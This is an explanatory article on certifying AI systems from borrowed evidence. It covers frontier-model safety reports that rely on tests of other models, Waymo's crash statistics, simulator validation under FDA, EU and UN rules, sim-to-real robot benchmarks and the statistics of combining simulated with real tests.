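# Certifying new AI systems from simulation, earlier test results and reused components

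## Why evaluators rely on evidence from other systems

Certifying an AI system means deciding that it meets stated requirements for a stated use. A regulator or an outside assessor may make that decision, as may the company that built the system, though that is certification in a looser sense. Part of the evidence for the decision usually comes from a simulator, an earlier system's results, or the assessment of a part that several systems share, rather than from real-world tests of the new system.

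In July 2026 Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap language model for high-volume jobs such as translation. *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), Google DeepMind's report on the model's capabilities and safety, covers some tests of the model itself, including automated checks for harmful text and a manual search for weaknesses by specialist teams. For the most severe risks, Google relied on tests of a different model. Google DeepMind's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro describes the company's Critical Capability Levels as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or help with weapons. Google had tested the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that it reached none of these levels. The company concluded that Flash-Lite showed no "material increases in performance" over 3.1 Pro in the relevant domains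 and so was unlikely to reach any of them either.

The reasoning is plausible, and Google had used a simpler form of it before. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) gave as the reason that the new model was "less capable" than Gemini 3 Pro. But a model can be weaker overall and stronger in one domain. Google writes that Flash-Lite "excels at agents and coding", and coding skill is relevant to cyberattacks. Flash-Lite also scored 54.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer terminal, up from its predecessor's 31.0%, so the predecessor's results would have been a poor basis. The argument therefore depends entirely on the comparison with 3.1 Pro, which Google does not provide. The benchmark table in Flash-Lite's model card compares it with its predecessor and two small rival models. Google also does not state how large an increase would count as material.

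### Who decides

For Flash-Lite, Google set the thresholds, ran the tests, and made the argument and the decision. Most developers of frontier language models, the most capable of their time, work this way. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. OpenAI reports in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that the group determined neither model reached the "High" threshold in biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

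This kind of self-assessment can be careful, since developers know their models better than outsiders do. But the company judging the argument for skipping a test also gains from the launch. Anyone reviewing the decision later should check whether the company named a finding that would have made it run the full tests, because without one the argument could hardly have failed.

Vehicles and medical devices face more official control than language models. A carmaker in the European Union needs a national authority's approval before it can sell a new type of car, and the UN rules for automated driving also rely on such authorities. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration must clear or approve most medical devices of moderate or high risk. The difference is smaller for American cars, because carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. Waymo,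 which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, describes an internal Safety Framework, which includes approval guidelines for each new software release, and a Safety Case, which is a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

Robots that run on newer AI models fall between these regimes. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) judged the existing policies for industrial robots and automated vehicles insufficient for such machines and called for mandatory testing and certification. They objected, in part, that current rules are poorly suited to highly autonomous robots that keep learning, because their behaviour may change after the assessment.

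### Three kinds of borrowed evidence

A fresh test is one run on the new system itself. Borrowed evidence is any evidence that does not come from testing the new system in real conditions. It supports a certification only together with a transfer argument, which is the set of reasons for believing that the evidence holds for the new system.

Simulation lets an evaluator examine events that nobody could stage on a road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its own software for the drivers involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had set it off, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The perfect score is partly to be expected, because software that keeps to the speed limit does not start a crash that began with speeding. The 82% figure depends more on the simulator. Its transfer argument is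 that the simulated vehicles move, brake and react as real ones would, in the respects that determine whether they collide. Roboticists have long seen this argument fail, and Perlo and colleagues describe the "reality gap", the persistent difficulty of getting models trained purely in simulation to act as intended in the physical world.

Earlier results come from a system already assessed, as in the Flash-Lite case. The transfer argument is that the two systems do not differ in any way that would change the result. This is harder to argue when the new system is better than the old one. In *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (September 2026), Google DeepMind relied on tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash while presenting the new model as an advance in software engineering. Because the company could not argue that the new model was less capable, it argued that the gains did not extend materially to the dangerous domains.

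Reused components have the longest record in engineering. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gives the example of the curtain airbag. Engineers test its inflation time and fill capacity over a range of temperatures and impact configurations, and then crash whole cars in a laboratory. According to the report, this works because the airbag is simple and its operating conditions are easy to define and recreate. Every component assessment makes assumptions about operating conditions, and anyone who reuses the results must argue that the new system meets them. Assessing a vision program with one camera at one height also involves assumptions, but they are harder to list than the temperatures for an airbag.

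In each case, evaluators save work because checking a transfer argument is usually easier than establishing the original result again. For example, comparing two language models on a moderate set of tasks takes less work than repeating a full assessment of weapons and cyber risks. But relying on a transfer argument also adds a new way to be wrong, because if the argument is false, even thousands of good results prove nothing about the new system.

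### Inside and outside the validated range

The further a new case is from what has been tested, the stronger the transfer argument has to be. The validated range of a simulator or a component is the set of conditions and designs for which someone has checked its results against reality. Suppose engineers fire an airbag at −30, 20 and 80 degrees Celsius and it fills in time at each temperature. If they claim that it will also work at 50 degrees, they are interpolating between tested temperatures, whereas a claim about 110 degrees is an extrapolation beyond them.

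Interpolation can also fail if the material changes abruptly between two tested temperatures, but further tests inside the range would find the change. Outside the range, the existing results do not limit how wrong the claim may be, and only other knowledge, such as the chemistry of the propellant, can support it. A combination of conditions may fall outside the tested range even when each condition is within it. For example, tests in rain by day and in dry weather by night do not cover rain by night.

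Waymo's crash record covers surface streets in five areas (Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta), none with appreciable snow. It leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. Anyone who cites the record for a winter in Minneapolis is extrapolating. Results also vary within the five areas. Waymo counts 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles and 90% fewer in San Francisco. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, the research institute of the American car insurers examined 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes overall, but 4% more in Austin. That study counted crashes of all kinds over an earlier period, so it does not contradict Waymo's own figure of 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but it does show that an average may not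 hold in every city.

Nobody has an instrument that measures a language model's conditions of use the way a thermometer measures temperature. Those conditions include the language of the request, the length of the task and the scaffold, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. Evaluators mostly compare models by their benchmark scores instead. Google's argument for Flash-Lite amounts to a claim that the new model falls within the range already covered by tests of 3.1 Pro, and that argument is only as reliable as the scores used to compare the two models.

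### Why fresh tests alone run out

Evaluators need these arguments because thorough testing of the new system soon becomes impractical when failures are rare. A short derivation gives the number of tests required.

Suppose a system fails with probability p in any one test, and the tests are independent of one another. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the evaluator sees n passes and no failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which so clean a run would have had only a 5% chance:

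(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

An evaluator needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. This follows from what statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, the system would pass all 30,000 tests at most one time in twenty.

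A single failure raises the requirement from 30,000 tests to about 47,000. Even a system ten times better than the target, failing on average once in 100,000 tests, has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 30,000. The tests must also be independent and resemble real use, so 30,000 prompts that reword the same 300 questions provide far less evidence than 30,000 independent tests. Yet 1 in 10,000 is a modest standard for a product with many users, since it allows a hundred failures a day in a million daily conversations.

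The best-known application dates from 2016, when Kalra and Paddock asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show they were as safe as human drivers. Traffic in the United States had killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. They treated each mile as a test and a death as a failure. Dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and Google's whole test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015. Estimating the death rate takes much longer than putting an upper bound on it. If the rate equaled the human one, estimating it to within 20% would require 96 deaths, or some 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100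 million miles, so a few million miles without one would have been enough to show that the vehicles injured people no more often than human drivers did.

Fleets have grown since. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million in July. This is ample distance for assessing serious crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%. For deaths alone, the company says it still has too few miles to draw a statistically significant conclusion. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so by the rule of three, even a record of no deaths would barely reach statistical significance.

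More driving also does not solve the problem that the software keeps changing. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* from a discussion among system-safety specialists, agrees with the RAND conclusion but notes that it assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo pools its miles across many software releases. It reasonably explains that splitting them would weaken the statistics, and says that it judges each new release by other methods. But a release used for one quarter at the present pace would gather only about 50 million miles. Even with no deaths, that would show only that the death rate is below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate. The rest of the record comes from earlier software, so using it as evidence for the new release requires an argument that it transfers, as with any other borrowed evidence.

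Language models change even faster. Android Authority noted that Gemini 3.8 Flash was Google's third Flash release in six weeks. A risk assessment that takes longer than the interval between releases will always describe an older model. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers of self-driving cars could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone and would have to find other methods, and that some uncertainty would probably remain even then.

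An evaluator who has to borrow evidence starts with the claim, including the failure rate or capability limit it states. The evaluator then decides whether a simulator is fit to support that claim, how to combine its results with real tests, and which earlier results still apply to the new system. The next step is to judge what the reused components show about the whole system and how far smaller or older designs predict a new one. Any question the borrowed evidence leaves open requires new tests before approval and checks after release.

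## Showing that a simulator is fit for the claim

A driving simulator may reproduce braking on dry asphalt almost perfectly and still be useless for judging whether a camera will detect a pedestrian in low sun. Evaluators therefore judge a simulator for a particular context of use, meaning the question it is used to answer and the conditions in which people will rely on the answer. The simulator's credibility is the degree to which the evidence justifies that reliance.

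Medical engineers have an unusually explicit procedure for showing that a simulator is fit for a claim, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018 as a standard called V&V 40, short for verification and validation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises the standard, and its *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) sets out a risk-based way for device makers to assess their models. Lenz (2022), commenting on the draft of the same title, quotes the FDA's reason for writing it, which was that submissions "often lack a clear rationale" for trusting a model in its context of use.

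Nothing in the procedure is peculiar to medicine. Suppose a company wants approval to run driverless shuttles in the rain and has simulated their emergency stops. (The figures for this shuttle are invented.)

### Setting the standard before the tests

The company first writes down the question, which is whether the shuttle will stop in time if a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. The context of use adds the conditions, which are speeds up to 50 km/h on wet, level asphalt with a full load and legal tyres. It also specifies the simulator's output, which is the distance the shuttle travels from when the pedestrian becomes visible until it stops. This narrow wording makes it clear that the claim does not cover ice, hills or whether the shuttle recognises the pedestrian.

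The team next rates model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is the weight of the simulator's result in the decision, compared with all the other evidence. It is high if the simulator alone covers the wet road, and low if the company will also brake a real shuttle on a wet track at every speed. Decision consequence is the harm that would follow from a wrong decision, which for a pedestrian may be death. V&V 40 combines the two into model risk, but there is no formula for this, so the team has to argue for its ratings, and two honest teams could arrive at different ones.

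The company then decides how closely the simulator must agree with reality, with a stricter requirement when the model risk is higher. V&V 40 divides the work into 13 credibility factors, such as the quality of the software, the choice of test conditions and the relevance of the tests to the context of use, and the team sets a goal for each. For the shuttle, the permissible error follows from the claim. The simulated stop takes about 26 metres, which leaves a margin of about 4 metres. If the error is larger than that, a stop that is safe in the simulator could end in a collision. Because that consequence is severe, the company has to show that even the largest plausible error fits within the margin. A reviewer should check that the company set this requirement before seeing the test results, since almost any simulator can meet a standard chosen afterwards.

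In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance proposing a similar procedure for AI models whose output supports decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. In the first three of its seven steps, a drug company states the question, defines the context of use and rates the risk by the same two factors. It then writes a plan for establishing the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate. In one of the FDA's examples, a company wants a model to identify patients at low risk of a life-threatening reaction to a drug, who need not stay in hospital for observation after a dose. Both factors are rated high because the model alone would decide and a mistake could be fatal. In another example, a model checks the fill level of every vial on a production line, but the manufacturer also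 measures a sample from each batch, which lowers the model's influence.

The two FDA procedures differ mainly in the kind of model they cover. The device guidance applies to models built on physics or biological mechanisms. It excludes standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. Engineers can't check a trained network one equation at a time, as they can a physical model, so under the drug draft a company has to explain much more about its data: where they came from, whether they represent the patients in question, and whether the test data were independent of the training data. The company also has to plan for performance that drifts after deployment. If the model falls short, remedies under the draft include adding other evidence so that less depends on the model, or narrowing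 the context of use. The shuttle company could also use either remedy.

### Verification, calibration and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, calibration and validation, although the words are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a framework for judging evidence from simulators and other closed test environments, defines verification as checking whether an implementation solves its specified model. Validation checks whether the model represents reality well enough for the intended use. Calibration comes between the two and adjusts the model's unknown quantities until its output fits some measurements.

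To verify the code, the shuttle's engineers run cases whose exact answer they know. A vehicle that brakes from speed v at a constant deceleration a travels

d = v² / 2a

before it stops. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and 5 metres per second squared, that comes to 19.3 metres. If the program returns 21, it contains an error. The engineers also halve the simulator's time step and run it again. If the result moves by 0.1 metres, the numerical error is probably of about that size. None of this shows whether 5 metres per second squared is the right figure for a wet road.

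The shuttle takes perhaps half a second to react and build up brake pressure. It travels 6.9 metres in that time, which brings the total stopping distance to 26.2 metres. The engineers don't know exactly how long the delay is or how well the tyres grip, so they calibrate the simulator by adjusting both values until it reproduces a set of measured stops.

A close fit at this stage proves little, because wrong values can compensate for each other. Suppose the true deceleration is 5 m/s² and the true delay is 0.5 seconds, but calibration has settled on 5.5 m/s² and about 0.63 seconds. At 50 km/h the simulator still gives the correct stopping distance, 26.2 metres, so tests at that speed alone would not reveal the error. At 80 km/h it gives 58.8 metres, but the real vehicle needs 60.5, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed while the distance covered during the delay grows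 in proportion to speed.

Validation therefore needs measurements that were not used in calibration. The engineers record the simulator's predictions, then brake the real shuttle on other days, at other speeds and with other loads within the context of use. Setting aside a random fifth of the original stops is a weaker check, because those stops had the same track, tyres and weather as the rest.

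### How close is close enough

Even a perfect simulator would disagree slightly with measurements, because the measurements have errors too. A related ASME standard, V&V 20, gives a way to separate the simulator's own error from the rest. Let S be the simulated value, D the measured one, and E = S − D the difference. The uncertainty in that difference is

u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

where u_num comes from the numerical method, u_input from imperfect knowledge of inputs such as the depth of water on the track, and u_D from the measurements. The error due to the model itself then lies, with roughly 95% confidence, within E ± 2u. The formula assumes that the three sources of uncertainty are independent, and the 95% also assumes that the errors are roughly bell-shaped.

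Suppose the real shuttle stopped in 27.4 metres on average. The simulator's figure of 26.2 is 1.2 metres too short. With uncertainties of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 metres, u is about 0.6, so the simulator's stops may be anything from 2.4 metres too short to almost exactly right. The true average could therefore be as long as 28.6 metres. Individual stops also vary, and if the longest exceed the average by a metre, the shuttle may need 29.6 metres, which is still 40 centimetres inside the claimed limit. A simulator that matched the measured average but had an uncertainty u of 2 metres would have failed, because the true average might be as long as 31.4 metres. Statisticians can also correct simulated results for a known error.

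The last step is to record the validated range: the speeds, loads, water depths and tyres tested, and the version of the driving software. Anyone who later wants to use the simulator at 60 km/h can then see that this is an extrapolation. The record should also name the simulator's version because, as Singh and colleagues point out, changes to a physics engine, graphics component or solver setting can alter the outcome of a simulated test. Old validation results may therefore not describe the simulator now in use.

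### Vision does not validate touch

The shuttle company measured only the stopping distance. Most simulators of robots and vehicles reproduce many things at once, and a close match in one does not show that the others are accurate. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot arm whose control model takes in camera images and spoken or written instructions. The model passes a large set of simulated tests but then makes unsafe contact when it controls the real arm. The simulated gripper had yielded in an idealised way and the simulated clock had none of the irregular delays of a real computer, and more realistic images would not have exposed either problem.

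Their remedy is a principle they call channel specificity, which means validating the particular channel the claim depends on. A channel is a single route by which the system and its surroundings affect each other, such as vision, contact force or timing. A simulator that renders a grasp convincingly still needs separate evidence that its contact forces are realistic. The table simplifies the comparisons with reality that they propose for four channels.

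| Channel | What to compare with reality | What a poor check can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and surroundings | Camera, radar and lidar readings; the behaviour of other road users | Lifelike images with unrealistic sensor errors |
| Timing | Delays, their variation and missed deadlines under the real computing load | A correct action that comes too late |
| Motion and contact | The response of motors and brakes; contact behaviour | An ideal actuator that masks an unsafe command |
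| Network | Delay, lost messages and the behaviour of the communication protocol | A controller acting on stale information |

When a claim depends on several channels, the authors cap it at the weakest. An evaluator grades the evidence for each necessary dimension d as absent, weak, moderate or strong, written e(d). The support for a deployment claim D is then at most

L(D) = min e(d)

over all the dimensions whose failure would invalidate the argument. Take the claim that high simulated task success makes a robot arm safe to work beside people. The authors grade the evidence on contact, timing and deliberate attacks as weak, and that on the match between ordinary simulated and real tasks as moderate. The claim as a whole is therefore weak, and no improvement in the moderate evidence can raise it. The simulation still supports a smaller claim, a comparison of task performance in the conditions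 where somebody has paired simulated with real runs.

The grades are the authors' judgements about example configurations and are not based on new experiments. The rule gives no failure probability, and the authors say that strong grades in every channel would not prove that the channels are sufficient together. It is useful because it stops a reviewer from averaging a strong channel with a weak one. An applicant could get around it by declaring an inconvenient channel irrelevant, so the list of necessary channels has to follow from an analysis of what could go wrong. The authors also graded whole families of test environments against deployment claims, and none earned a strong grade for sensing, physical response or transfer to the real world.

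A safeguard can change which channels matter. If a hardware interlock cuts the arm's power whenever the contact force exceeds a limit, the safety claim depends on the interlock's force sensor, its speed and its ability to stop the motors, and much less on the control model's inputs. This works only if the interlock is separate from the ordinary control path. An emergency stop that shares a message queue with the robot's ordinary commands would fail with them if the queue were blocked.

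Simulators that are themselves trained networks are harder to validate. Nvidia's Cosmos, for instance, generates video-like continuations of a scene for training and testing robots. In a conventional physics engine, an engineer can look up the friction coefficient and test it against measurements. A generated scene may look right even when an object moves without enough force behind it, and Nvidia reports physical inaccuracies in scenes with a lot of contact. An evaluator would need to test separately whether the generated motion obeys the physical constraints relevant to the claim.

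The same reasoning applies to software agents, which have no physical channels. Singh and colleagues consider a language model that completes tasks on imitation websites and conclude that its success there cannot establish that it is safe with real accounts. There is no evidence that anything would contain its mistakes in a real account, so the safety claim gets the lowest grade however well the model performs.

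### A simulated patient in place of animals

In January 2008 the FDA accepted a computer simulator of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for the animal trials it had required before insulin controllers could be tested on people. People with the disease make little or no insulin. A controller uses readings from a glucose sensor under the skin to set how much insulin a pump delivers. Too large a dose can push blood glucose dangerously low.

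Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built the simulator, and four of them, Kovatchev, Breton, Dalla Man and Cobelli, described it in 2009. It contained 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, whose characteristics spanned the variation found in real patients. The developers modelled the body, sensor and pump separately, reproducing the errors of commercial glucose sensors and the way pumps deliver insulin in small steps. They validated the simulator against clinical data in several ways. They checked that a unit of insulin lowered glucose by a realistic range of amounts across the virtual population. They also reproduced glucose traces from children in a clinical trial and from adults whose glucose doctors had deliberately brought down to a moderately low level.

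The simulator had a narrow context of use: helping to decide whether a controller was safe enough to try on a few people under close medical supervision. It had a large influence on that decision because it replaced animal testing entirely, but doctors would be present to correct a bad dose. Animal testing was also imperfect, since a handful of animals cannot represent the differences between a small child and a large adult, which the 300 virtual patients were meant to cover.

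The simulator saved years of animal work at the start, but all the human trials remained, and they provided the evidence that the treatment was effective. In 2008 and 2009 the researchers tested a controller designed entirely in the simulator on 20 adults in Virginia, Padova and Montpellier. Each spent two 22-hour sessions in a clinic, one with the controller and one dosing insulin as usual under a doctor's supervision. There were 23 episodes of low glucose at night with the usual dosing and 5 with the controller. A later controller that grew out of the Virginia work went through a six-month trial with 168 people living at home, published in 2019. Those who used it increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. The FDA authorised the product at the end of 2019.

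The simulator's validated range also had to expand as controllers did more. The 2008 version represented a single meal and left out how a patient's response to insulin changes over the day, so its range only partly covered a controller meant to run day and night. The developers later improved the model's behaviour at low glucose and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose and that some newer controllers also deliver. They eventually extended the model to a full day.

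### How a good match can mislead

A report may show close agreement between a simulator and real measurements and still give a false impression. One common way is to tune on the validation data. The engineers compare the simulator with the data they had set aside, find the match disappointing, adjust a parameter and compare again. After a few rounds the agreement is good, but the data have become calibration data. Suppose an inadequate setting has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the engineers try 20 such settings and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

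1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

In practice the settings are compared with the same measurements and are often similar, so the chance will usually be lower, though still well above 5%. A reviewer can ask how many times the team ran the comparison and what it changed in between. It is safer for someone outside the team to hold the final data and release them once.

An average can also hide large errors in particular conditions. If a simulator errs by 0.3 metres on each of 90 dry-road stops and predicts stopping distances 4 metres too short on each of 10 wet-road stops, its average error is 0.67 metres. That is below a limit of one metre, but relying on the simulator for wet roads would be dangerous. Averaging signed errors hides even more, because overestimates cancel underestimates. The applicant should report the size and direction of errors separately for each condition that matters, and should choose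 those conditions before looking at the data. Ten wet stops may be too few to support a conclusion, in which case the applicant needs more of them.

The hardest problem to see in a validation report is that all the tests may have used old designs. A simulator that was accurate for last year's shuttle, which braked early and gently, can be wrong for this year's, which brakes late and hard enough to bring the tyres close to their limit of grip. This can happen even when the road, weather and speeds are all within the validated range. The risk grows if the developers also used the simulator to improve the design, because the controller with the best simulated score among a thousand candidates is likely to have benefited from some error in the simulator. A robot that learns in simulation goes through this kind of selection automatically and may come to depend on a simulated surface that never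 lets an object slip.

Only real tests of new designs can reveal this. Singh and colleagues give the example of SIMPLER, which runs several robot control models on paired real and simulated tasks and checks, among other things, whether the simulator ranks them in the same order as the real tests do. Agreement across dissimilar models gives some reason to trust the ranking of the next one, but it does not give a failure rate. A simulator could rank five robots correctly and still predict only half the accidents each would have, so accurate ranking is much more useful for choosing between two designs than for approving one against an absolute limit.

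### What vehicle regulators demand

The European Union has set legal requirements for driving simulators since 2022 through the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. The Commission explains in the preamble that authorities need criteria for assessing results from "virtual toolchains", meaning all the models and programs behind a simulated test. Annex III of the 2022 text lists five properties to assess: what the toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the intended driving conditions. Manufacturers have to document assumptions and limitations, verify the code, validate the models and describe the uncertainty. The annex also describes validating sensor and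 vehicle models separately before validating them together, which is close to the channel-by-channel approach. The Commission has since amended the regulation, so applicants now need the consolidated version of 24 March 2026.

A similar requirement already exists for cars that assist a human driver. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171*, which took effect in September 2024, has an annex of principles for assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains.

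In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved common rules for self-driving vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations of their kind. There are two instruments because countries belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the draft, document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137, on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027.

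The second instrument is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement to which the United States belongs. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rulemaking, lists it as No. 26. It does not bind manufacturers directly. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, each member is expected to begin adopting all or part of the regulation into national law, and a country that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

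According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the global regulation requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing and to present a safety case for the whole driving task. Simulation can therefore be only part of the evidence. An amendment put forward shortly before the June vote, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers document each simulation toolchain's scope and limitations, much as the shuttle company recorded its validated range. The European Commission has proposed guidance that any virtual confirmatory tests run by an authority should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.

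Neither instrument reduces credibility to a single score. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them told the forum in March that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This leaves room for very different vehicles, but two authorities could disagree about whether the same validation data show a good enough match. A guidance document with explanations and examples, some on simulation credibility, may reduce such disagreement, but it cannot add obligations and was still under revision in September 2026. Regulators who want to extend virtual testing to other vehicle rules face the same difficulty. After a workshop in May, France reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* that participants still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and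 levels of credibility. Until they do, the applicant has to propose and defend the permissible error, and the authority has to decide whether to accept it.

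## Combining simulated and real tests in one estimate

Once a company has shown that its simulator is fit for a claim, it can run thousands of simulated tests for the cost of a few real ones. The simulated tests' value as evidence depends on how closely their results agree with real ones. Most published measurements of that agreement come from robot arms. Researchers run several policies (programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements), each both in a simulator and on a real arm.

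### Right order, wrong success rates

Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, built a simulated copy of a cheap 3D-printed arm and its table. Five policies each attempted 45 layouts of household objects, once in the simulator and once on the real arm, for 225 real trials in all. The simulator ranked the five policies correctly but overstated their success rates by between 9 and 31 percentage points. The best policy succeeded in 84% of simulated trials and 64% of real ones. GR00T N1.7, which ranked in the middle, succeeded in 56% and 24%, so an assessor who relied on the simulator and required a 50% success rate would have approved it by mistake. Hickok attributes part of the gap to a plastic bin that was much lighter in reality than in the simulator, so the real arm easily knocked it out of place.

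Other simulators have done worse at ranking. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks in three simulators and compared the results with 1,115 real trials. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly and near 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.70 for REALM, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER, which Singh and colleagues had cited for its paired real and simulated tasks. The correlation also varied widely with the test conditions. VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when they altered the lighting or blurred the images. These figures are rough because, with only five policies, swapping two neighbours in a perfect order lowers the correlation to 0.9.

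Many newer simulators reconstruct a real scene from photographs or scans, and these can instead underestimate real success. In *DREAM* (2026), which covers three types of policy and two tasks, simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one case, although simulated and real tests agreed on how the policies compared. The errors in *SimFoundry* (2026) are larger. Three policies stacked dishes successfully in 100%, 100% and 40% of real trials, but in 34%, 64% and 0% of simulated ones. The two sets of rates still had a correlation of 0.88, so correlation can be high even when a simulated success rate is wrong by 66 points. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) extends reconstruction to soft objects and reports correlations of 0.897 or higher. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) has a much more limited check, with three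 policies on a single task, because its scenes come from old videos and are hard to rebuild in a laboratory.

Video-generating simulators like Nvidia's Cosmos are known as world models. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that such a model preserved the relative ranking of policies but had trouble generating realistic contact with objects. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over 90 matched sessions, or 540 evaluations, and found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. However, the world model was given each policy's sequence of actions, so no policy had to react to the generated images. The comparison therefore tested whether the model can predict the outcome of known actions, which is easier than predicting what a policy will do in a new situation.

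When a policy reacts to generated images, a small flaw in an image can change its next action. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tests three policies on 17 tasks this way. Some of the world models reversed the real order of two policies when the researchers generated each video in only two steps to save computation. World models also tend to make tasks too easy. Scores were slightly too high in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), which used four tasks with 20 starting positions each, and in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), which used three tasks with only five real runs per task and policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces this partly to models that show a completed grasp when the gripper missed the object, though this finding comes from comparison with a physics simulator, not a real robot.

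An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard discount to simulated success rates. The error may be positive or negative, and in Hickok's experiment it differed by more than 20 points between policies in the same simulator. Measuring the error for a particular policy requires real tests of that policy.

### Correcting the real result

Suppose a company tests its parcel-sorting robot on 100 real parcels, drawn at random from those it will have to handle, and the robot succeeds with 82. In simulation, the robot succeeds with 90 of the same 100 parcels and with 87% of another 900. The simulator is too optimistic, but its two results can still be compared with each other. The simulated robot did better on the 100 parcels than on the other 900, which suggests that the 100 happened to be slightly easier than usual. The company should therefore estimate the real success rate at a little below 82%.

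Let R be the average real result on the paired cases, S_pair the average simulated result on those same cases, and S_extra the average on the additional ones. The corrected estimate is

estimate = R − b × (S_pair − S_extra)

where the coefficient b determines how strongly the estimate responds to the simulator. With b = 0.6, it is 0.82 − 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.87), or about 80%. If the simulator overstated success by the same amount everywhere, the error would cancel in the subtraction. More generally, as long as both sets of cases come from the same conditions, S_pair and S_extra differ only by chance. A correction with b fixed in advance then averages out to zero, and the estimate has no systematic error even if the simulator is poor.

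Statisticians call the simulated result a control variate. Its purpose is to reduce the variance of the estimate, meaning how much the estimate would fluctuate if the company repeated the whole exercise. Let σ_R² be the variance of a single real result, σ_S² that of a single simulated result, and ρ the correlation between the two on the same case. With n paired cases and k extra simulations, the variance of the estimate is

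V = (σ_R² − 2bρσ_Rσ_S + b²σ_S²)/n + b²σ_S²/k

The first term comes from the paired cases, where real and simulated results vary together. The second is the uncertainty in the extra simulations. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best coefficient:

b = ρ × (σ_R/σ_S) × k/(n + k)

Substituting it into the formula for V leaves

V = (σ_R²/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(n + k))

The factor σ_R²/n is the variance the company would get from the real tests alone, so the expression in brackets is the fraction of that variance that remains after adding the simulated tests. For n = 100, k = 900 and ρ = 0.9, that fraction is 1 − 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.271. The combined estimate is then as precise as one from 100/0.271, or about 369, real tests alone.

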